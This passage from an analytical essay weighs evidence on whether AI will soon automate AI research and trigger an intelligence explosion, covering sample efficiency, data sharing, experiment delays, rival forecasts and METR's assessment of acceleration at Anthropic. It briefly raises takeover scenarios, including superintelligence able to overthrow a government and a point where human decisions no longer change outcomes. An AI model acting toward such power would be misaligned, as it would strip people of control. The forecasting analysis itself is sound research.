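where *L*₀, *a* and *b* are constants. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The network would then need about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. A gap of many thousands therefore can't come from size alone, unless the formula fails for networks so much larger than the ones that researchers fitted it to. It may well fail at extremes. In a podcast from Forethought, James Tillman doubts an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years.

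*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the difference in how much data people and deep learning systems need to what people already know when they start a new task. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise what they were for. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

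Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even on this optimistic view, the algorithm would need hundreds of times as much driving as a teenager. Patel similarly argues that even after a model has finished pre-training, developers still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want it to have, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

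Patel sees little sign that sample efficiency has improved in the last few years. He thinks most progress came from more and better data, and his evidence is that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can collect good training data by querying a model but can't see the methods its developer used, so catching up should take longer if the methods mattered most. This evidence is indirect, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Still, Reed also attributes most of the progress to data, and Davidson says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become. The large annual gains in software efficiency don't settle whether sample efficiency has improved, because they are savings in compute, not in data.

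AI can do common tasks profitably despite poor sample efficiency because, as Patel points out, a company can train a model once, at great expense, and spread the cost over billions of uses. Poor sample efficiency matters more in jobs such as research, which often involve problems nobody prepared the model for.

### Whether inefficient learners can invent an efficient one

Reed and Davidson both think that trained networks transfer badly and that AI will eventually need records of real work. Davidson even thinks that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. They disagree about whether AI researchers that still learn inefficiently and practise mostly on digital tasks can invent a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. If so, AI will need only a modest amount of data from the outside world at the end, rather than a great deal all along, one skill at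 a time.

Davidson thinks they can, because AI researchers will have other advantages over human researchers, such as being far more numerous, faster and more widely read, and because people will continue for a while to do the parts of the work for which there is little data. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher will probably be worse at inventing new paradigms in particular. In his view, AI research itself consists of many skills that people learn on the job, such as running a huge cluster of chips or sensing which experiment is worth the money.

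A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a more precise version of this worry. Researchers need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and they have to keep updating it as the field changes. When a technique is new, they have only a few results to learn from. An AI may therefore need to be sample-efficient, or able to learn from little data, before it can be a good researcher. In that case, an intelligence explosion could not begin until AI had the ability that the explosion was supposed to produce.

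Researchers can measure success in the search for better learning algorithms, which is a great advantage over most real-world jobs. They can train a model with a new algorithm, give it an unfamiliar task and count how many examples it needs. This weakens Reed's claim that an isolated laboratory couldn't recognise a better algorithm. But each trial takes compute, and the advantages of some algorithms appear only in large models. Researchers might also be able to recognise a better algorithm without being close to finding one. People have looked for such an algorithm for decades, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would need months or many years.

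### Four months of recorded work

Davidson estimates how long the last stage would take if everyone cooperated. In each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head cameras, and after four months AI would have 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is correct, since 1,000 people each working for a third of a year would produce about 333 years of ordinary employment.

How much an AI could learn from those hours depends on how efficiently it learns. If it were as efficient as a person, they would amount to several whole careers of experience. If it needed a thousand times as much data, they would amount to only 600 hours, as much as each of the 1,000 people experienced during the recording. If it needed a million times as much, they would amount to 36 minutes. The four-month figure is therefore an estimate of how quickly AI could learn a job once the problem of sample efficiency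 is solved, and it doesn't make that problem any easier to solve.

Recording a thousand people for four months also wouldn't capture everything that one person sees in a long career, because no recording would follow a decision for more than four months. An AI could watch some engineers design a bridge and others inspect old ones, but it wouldn't see how a particular design choice turned out. Davidson adds that if only one person does a job, AI would have to shadow that person as an apprentice does, which would take longer.

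Money would probably not be the main obstacle. The US government classifies occupations into 867 detailed categories. Recording 1,000 people in each, at the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid bankers, would cost about $78 billion, less than a tenth of this year's investment in AI chips and data centres. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

Reed expects many small delays. Even if everyone at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks AI developers would need months of recordings before they could start. He expects their first attempt to fail, and learning to use this kind of data could bring the total delay to several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments for AI companies, says the limited supply of people who are very good at attacking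 AI systems constrains its work. He also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. This difficulty also depends on sample efficiency, because apprentices learn from messy experience too, and an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could use the recordings.

### Whether firms would share their data

Davidson worries more about consent than about recording. A company's private data often protects it from competitors, and if an AI learns from that data, its developer can sell the resulting skill to everyone else. Businesses now want AI suppliers to promise never to train on their data. Davidson expects this to change because AI companies could pay the owners more, perhaps in shares, than they could ever earn from the data themselves. AI companies could also train a separate AI for each customer that nobody else could use. Once one firm in an industry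 had agreed to share its data, he thinks, its competitors could not refuse for long.

Forethought also gives an example of how such deals could fail even though everyone would gain. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for all sandwiches and earn $1 each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company becomes the scarce supplier and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, half what they earned before. Even if all three agreed to split the $9 equally, each could get $4 instead of $3 by backing out while the others sold.

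The example applies best to industries where each firm knows something the others don't. TSMC's knowledge of chip making is hard to replace, so TSMC could refuse or ask an enormous price. Thousands of accountancy firms do much the same work, so an AI company needs only some of them. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, which is therefore more plausible for accountancy than for chip making.

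Exclusive deals would also leave each AI with much less to learn from. A firm with ten people in a role can supply only a hundredth as many recorded hours as Davidson's thousand people. That might be plenty for an AI that learns as well as a person, but it would be far too little for today's methods. Employees may also refuse to train their replacements, and privacy law may slow hospitals and banks. Davidson mentions both difficulties and expects competition to overcome them, but many large employers, such as schools, courts and government departments, face little competition.

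### Experiments that thinking cannot hurry

Some knowledge has to come from physical experiments, which take time however good the learner is. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made this criticism in a 2008 essay called "Thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as cancer and ageing. He argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading all existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and these can go only as fast as living cells grow.

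If a discovery takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for results, instant thinking would still leave the six years of waiting. On Kelly's argument, this wait limits the speed-up, much as a shortage of chips does in AI research. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If AI could pick out the ones that work, a research programme would need far fewer trials, although each trial would take just as long.

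Experiments already seem to hold back scientists who use AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to a later stage over the past two years, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter.

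Checking also takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they reported their own impressions. A longer list of untested ideas doesn't mean that discoveries have slowed, since a scientist with more ideas can test the best ones. But the answers fit Kelly's argument that faster thinking leaves more work waiting for the laboratory.

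The drug rentosertib shows how long testing can take. AI identified its biological target, an enzyme called TNIK, and generative AI designed the molecule to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks. The final trial is to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient in it received the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that, if things went well, approval would come three to four years after the trial began, or in about 2030. A more intelligent designer could have found a better molecule, but would still have had to wait a year to see the effects of 52 weeks of treatment.

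Other experiments are much quicker. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one developed and tested a new way to make organic compounds in 31 days. The AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Most of the reactions gave disappointing results at first, and human chemists helped to correct the conditions. The team produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. Planning took less than a thousandth of the 31 days, so faster planning would have saved almost no time. More robots might have helped, but James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

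These delays affect medicine and materials much more than AI software, whose experiments run on chips. They are therefore only a weak reason to think that an intelligence explosion can't start, though they are a strong reason to expect some of its benefits to arrive late. In Davidson's example, the explosion takes seven and a half months even with the lack of human data, but any drug that the new superintelligence designed would still have to go through trials.

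## Forecasts of an early and of a late singularity

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has four years left. People also still cite Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that a singularity would follow in 2045. He repeated both dates in a sequel in 2024.

Kurzweil derived 2045 from the price of computing. He calculated that a thousand dollars would by then buy 10^26 calculations a second, as many as he attributed to all human brains together. A thousand dollars now buys roughly 3 × 10^13 calculations a second, at about $30,000 for an H100. That number would have to double every five or six months to reach his figure by 2045, but the cost-effectiveness of AI chips doubles about every two and a half years. The calculation behind 2045 has therefore failed, although his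 date of 2029 for human-level AI looks far more reasonable now than it did to most of his critics. The isolation of artificial minds hardly came into his forecast, because he expected people to merge with their machines.

Recent forecasters rely much less on the price of chips. Most try to estimate when AI will take over AI research and how fast progress will be after that.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

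In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project is a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The group made many numerical predictions so that people could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. They thought progress might be even slower unless AI sped up the research, because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

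By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's own dates were much later than the scenario's. His median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again.

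The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Each also gives a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

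Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They infer that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4 per cent. They then tried several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their own model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

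The earliest of these dates deserves the least weight. A model that made the observation so unlikely was probably wrong about something, and keeping only its fastest runs doesn't correct the mistake. METR also wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold. The simple extrapolations are more persuasive because they don't assume that AI will accelerate research any further. But they rely on the recent pace continuing for another year or so, and Anthropic set that pace while its compute was growing several-fold a year.

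Kokotajlo doesn't expect a lack of outside data to cause much delay. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that AI's inefficiency at learning will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. Kokotajlo shares Davidson's position on isolation but has an earlier starting date.

Others put the odds a little lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

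### OpenAI's target and Patel's change of mind

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern", running on hundreds of thousands of chips, by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was still working towards the second. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and Altman warned that the company might miss it. An automated intern also needs someone to choose the problem and judge the result, so the hardest part of automating research is still to come.

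In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His forecast carries some weight because he used to argue for later dates. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

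Signs that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI were part of the reason, but his main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is learning to prove theorems but shows little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them by itself, whereas AI companies can use a method that makes training cheaper or models better without knowing why it works. They could gain a great deal from agents that keep trying combinations of known ideas.

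He gives the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had noticed before 2017 that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across long passages.

Patel makes a good case that AI research needs less originality than mathematics. The analogy between the two fields is weaker on compute, because an agent can check a proof on an ordinary computer but needs a share of the company's chips to test a new training method.

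Patel (2026) still thinks that AI learns poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he considers it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar jobs. His date for expert-level AI in every field therefore depends on automated researchers removing this weakness, and it has to be pushed back if they can't.

### How much progress one year could contain

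When AI will take over AI research and how fast AI would improve afterwards are separate questions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, address only the second. They assume that a company has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times the research labour. They also assume that the company's stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses to check for safety.

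| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year is impossible without a radically new approach to AI.

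These numbers rest on three assumptions. The first is that the new researchers initially speed up software work by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is that the returns to research, *r*, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as software approaches its limits. The third is that those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

The results depend mostly on the first assumption, the size of the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up that lasted a year would be enough, even if research never accelerated after that. Ten years of overall progress would need a twentyfold speed-up. Their assumptions give about a 60 per cent chance of an initial speed-up above sixfold and about a 17 per cent chance of one above twentyfold.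 These figures are almost the same as their final results, so the cases where research keeps accelerating seem to roughly balance those where it slows down.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers' guesses of how much such a workforce would speed up overall progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. *AI 2027* drew on interviews in which researchers guessed that working with only a tenth of their usual compute would slow them down by 40 per cent. Davidson and Houlden derive a 21-fold speed-up of software progress partly from that guess.

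They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of chips never caps progress. With the lower elasticity that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, and equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour would raise research effort only 4.8-fold. A year at that pace would produce about 2.4 years' worth of overall progress. That would still be remarkable, but it falls short of their threshold, and progress would probably slow afterwards.

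Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software in their model and assume that past trends continue, so they leave out the isolation argument. Davidson's later work on data shortages suggests that their results are somewhat too high. Even so, they are more cautious than *AI 2027*, since their model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the one in that scenario.

### Later dates

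Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, holds a view between the two camps. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He allows for later dates partly because he expects a world shortage of compute around 2028, which could hold progress back if algorithms depend on compute more than he thinks. He also suggests that AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

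Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the leading sceptic about a software intelligence explosion in the near future. In a debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, he said there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of one in the next three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance that an explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

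Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely that AI could keep improving itself many times over while its supply of chips and data stayed roughly fixed. In earlier work that Davidson and Houlden cite, he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, which is about one year of overall progress at the recent pace. A date of 2040 leaves companies more than a decade to build data centres and gather records of real work, so the shortages of chips and data could ease without a software explosion.

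Erdil does expect AI to advance in the meantime. By the end of 2027, he expects systems that can beat any video game sold in the online shop Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a plan.

Epoch AI's *The future of AI* (July 2026) gives another reason for delay. Even if AI produces millions of virtual researchers, limits on how well they can work in parallel could postpone a singularity. In the growth model, a low λ represents these limits. They would also weaken Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up, which relies on using 900 times the labour effectively.

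Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no date for a singularity in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, they see the length of clinical trials as a reason to study whether testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

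In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species. Neither essay shows that superintelligence is impossible. If AI became far better than people at reorganising companies or running trials, the pace at which people do these things might no longer be a reliable guide.

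They also argue that the gap is growing between AI performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. In their first results, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This weakens the claim that AI can already do the whole job of a researcher. It weakens Patel's argument less, because an AI company could profit from a faster training method even if no journal would accept the agent's paper on it.

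| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | View of compute | View of outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Current growth lasts long enough | Kokotajlo expects AI to learn efficiently soon afterwards |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Needs a very large stock of chips | None stated |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Many gains remain for agents to find by trial | AI research can be automated first |
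| Davidson and Houlden | Over three years' progress in one year, once AI does AI research | About 60% | Fixed, but extra labour can partly replace it | Not modelled separately |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | A shortage around 2028 may slow progress | Scarce examples of top human work may slow progress |
| Erdil, in Patel | Explosion yields AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | Fixed chips probably can't sustain it | Fixed real-world data probably can't either |
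| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Supply can grow by then | Supply can grow by then |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI transforms society | No date | Not the main limit | Open-ended work and slow institutions matter most |

### One debate, several events

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they date different things. AI could match the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel expects, and hospitals and courts could still take another twenty years to reorganise, as Kapoor and colleagues might expect. Mowshowitz lists six things that people date when they discuss "timelines", including when AI reaches some ability, when it has a physical impact, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

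Alexander dates two of the stages separately. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them, and he gives even odds that this gap will last less than ten years. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 puts the economic change in the mid-2040s, so he can sound like an optimist or a sceptic depending on which event he is asked about.

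Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the explosion will happen before 2029. Erdil's 2040 is his median date for the automation of all work, while Kokotajlo's 2027 is the year in which he thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over AI research. People often compare the two dates directly, which makes the dispute look larger than it is. They still disagree about whether an automated laboratory can get quickly from automating AI research to automating all work with the chips and data it already has.

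Forecasts of when machines will outperform people can shift by half a century depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of its latest round. The 1,580 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, which suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast for either event.

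A small survey in October 2026 also found that researchers disagree about what has already happened. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. About 26 per cent said recursive self-improvement already exists, while 35 per cent expected it to take between three and 25 years. About 22 per cent thought AGI was already here, but just over half thought it required a fundamental breakthrough.

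### What panels of experts expect, and how well they have done

The most careful recent survey gives much later dates than Patel or Kokotajlo. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, said 2047.

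The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 80 per cent chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. However, the panel was predicting when its members would agree that AGI had arrived, which might be some time after the system itself appeared. It also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

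The same panel has repeatedly underestimated progress. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

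Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

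This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. Most forecasts that people can already score concern benchmarks and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many where good records and clear tests are scarce. A forecaster could badly underestimate progress on programming problems and still be right about how long AI will take to learn a diplomat's job.

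Long-range forecasts also have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern. Their median date was 45 years away in 2016 but 18 years away at the end of 2024. Only about one in ten of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, were probably underrepresented.

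## Measurements that would tell the two views apart

Much of the disagreement between forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil concerns what happens inside a few companies, where outsiders can seldom measure anything. This began to change in 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal records and OpenAI published how often its AI agents complete real research tasks. These figures are good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but they don't show whether the speed-up would continue if chips or outside data were scarce. Other tests could show this, and companies could run several of them now.

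### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of access to the company. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

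METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. If the speed-up is rounded to a doubling, 80 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 1.7, the effect of AI that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

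METR also looked for anything that might block further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. Its view changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

The finding is only a limited test of the two objections, because METR measured a self-improvement loop that was not short of chips or contact with people. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and Anthropic's total compute was increasing several-fold a year. The company also had customers, staff and suppliers to provide new data. Every figure in the report is consistent with Erdil's view, because he doubts only that the loop could run for long on roughly fixed chips and data.

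METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and thinks the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

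Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and might help other companies go faster too. His reasoning is understandable, but without that evidence, the best measurement of the loop so far rests largely on trust in METR. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way.

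### Other explanations for a doubled pace

AI progress has nearly doubled in pace before, at a time when AI did very little research. The best score on Epoch AI's index, across all companies, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and links it to the same models. So a new training method can nearly double the pace once without starting a self-improvement loop, and Anthropic may have found another such method in late 2025.

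In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam offers two further explanations. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and he cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR excluded only training compute as a cause, so spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the acceleration AI caused.

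If Anthropic was mainly catching up, a company already at the front should have accelerated less. OpenAI's figures fit that idea. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version since late 2024. That is only 17 per cent faster, though the comparison is rough because the two versions differ, the periods overlap and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer.

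The obvious next step is to repeat METR's measurement. The pace should keep rising if AI's contribution compounds, whereas a new training method would raise it only once. If the pace doubled again smoothly over the year to October 2027, Anthropic would make as much progress in that year as it would have made in about 2.9 years at the old rate, compared with two years' worth if the pace stayed the same. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wider than that difference, so one more year of data from one company might not be enough. Similar assessments of several companies would help, especially if they covered work that is hard to grade.

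### What agents complete without help

In its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete researchers' individual tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that required code for running finished models. By broader category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia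 artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

Naam's case in September drew on OpenAI's earlier data, which covered January to July. Naam pointed out that agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

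A success rate of 46 per cent is useful to a researcher who can quickly recognise a failure, but it is far too low for an agent working alone. If a project consists of ten such tasks and one failure ruins it, an agent with that success rate would finish about one project in 2,400. At 79 per cent per task it would finish one in ten or eleven, and at 99 per cent nine in ten. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation understates their success. But it suggests that full automation could seem far away for a long time and then arrive quickly once agents become reliable. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that agents couldn't run a laboratory in 2026, but weaker evidence that they won't be able to in 2028.

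Anthropic instead measures how research work is divided between people and AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic measures the first of these on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

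The striking rise from 1 to 26 per cent comes from ratings that Anthropic's own models made using records such as Slack messages. The share also doesn't account for how much each piece of work mattered. OpenAI asked its researchers where the most important ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. If agents come up with a growing share of the ideas used in leading models, it will be much harder to argue that agents lack research taste.

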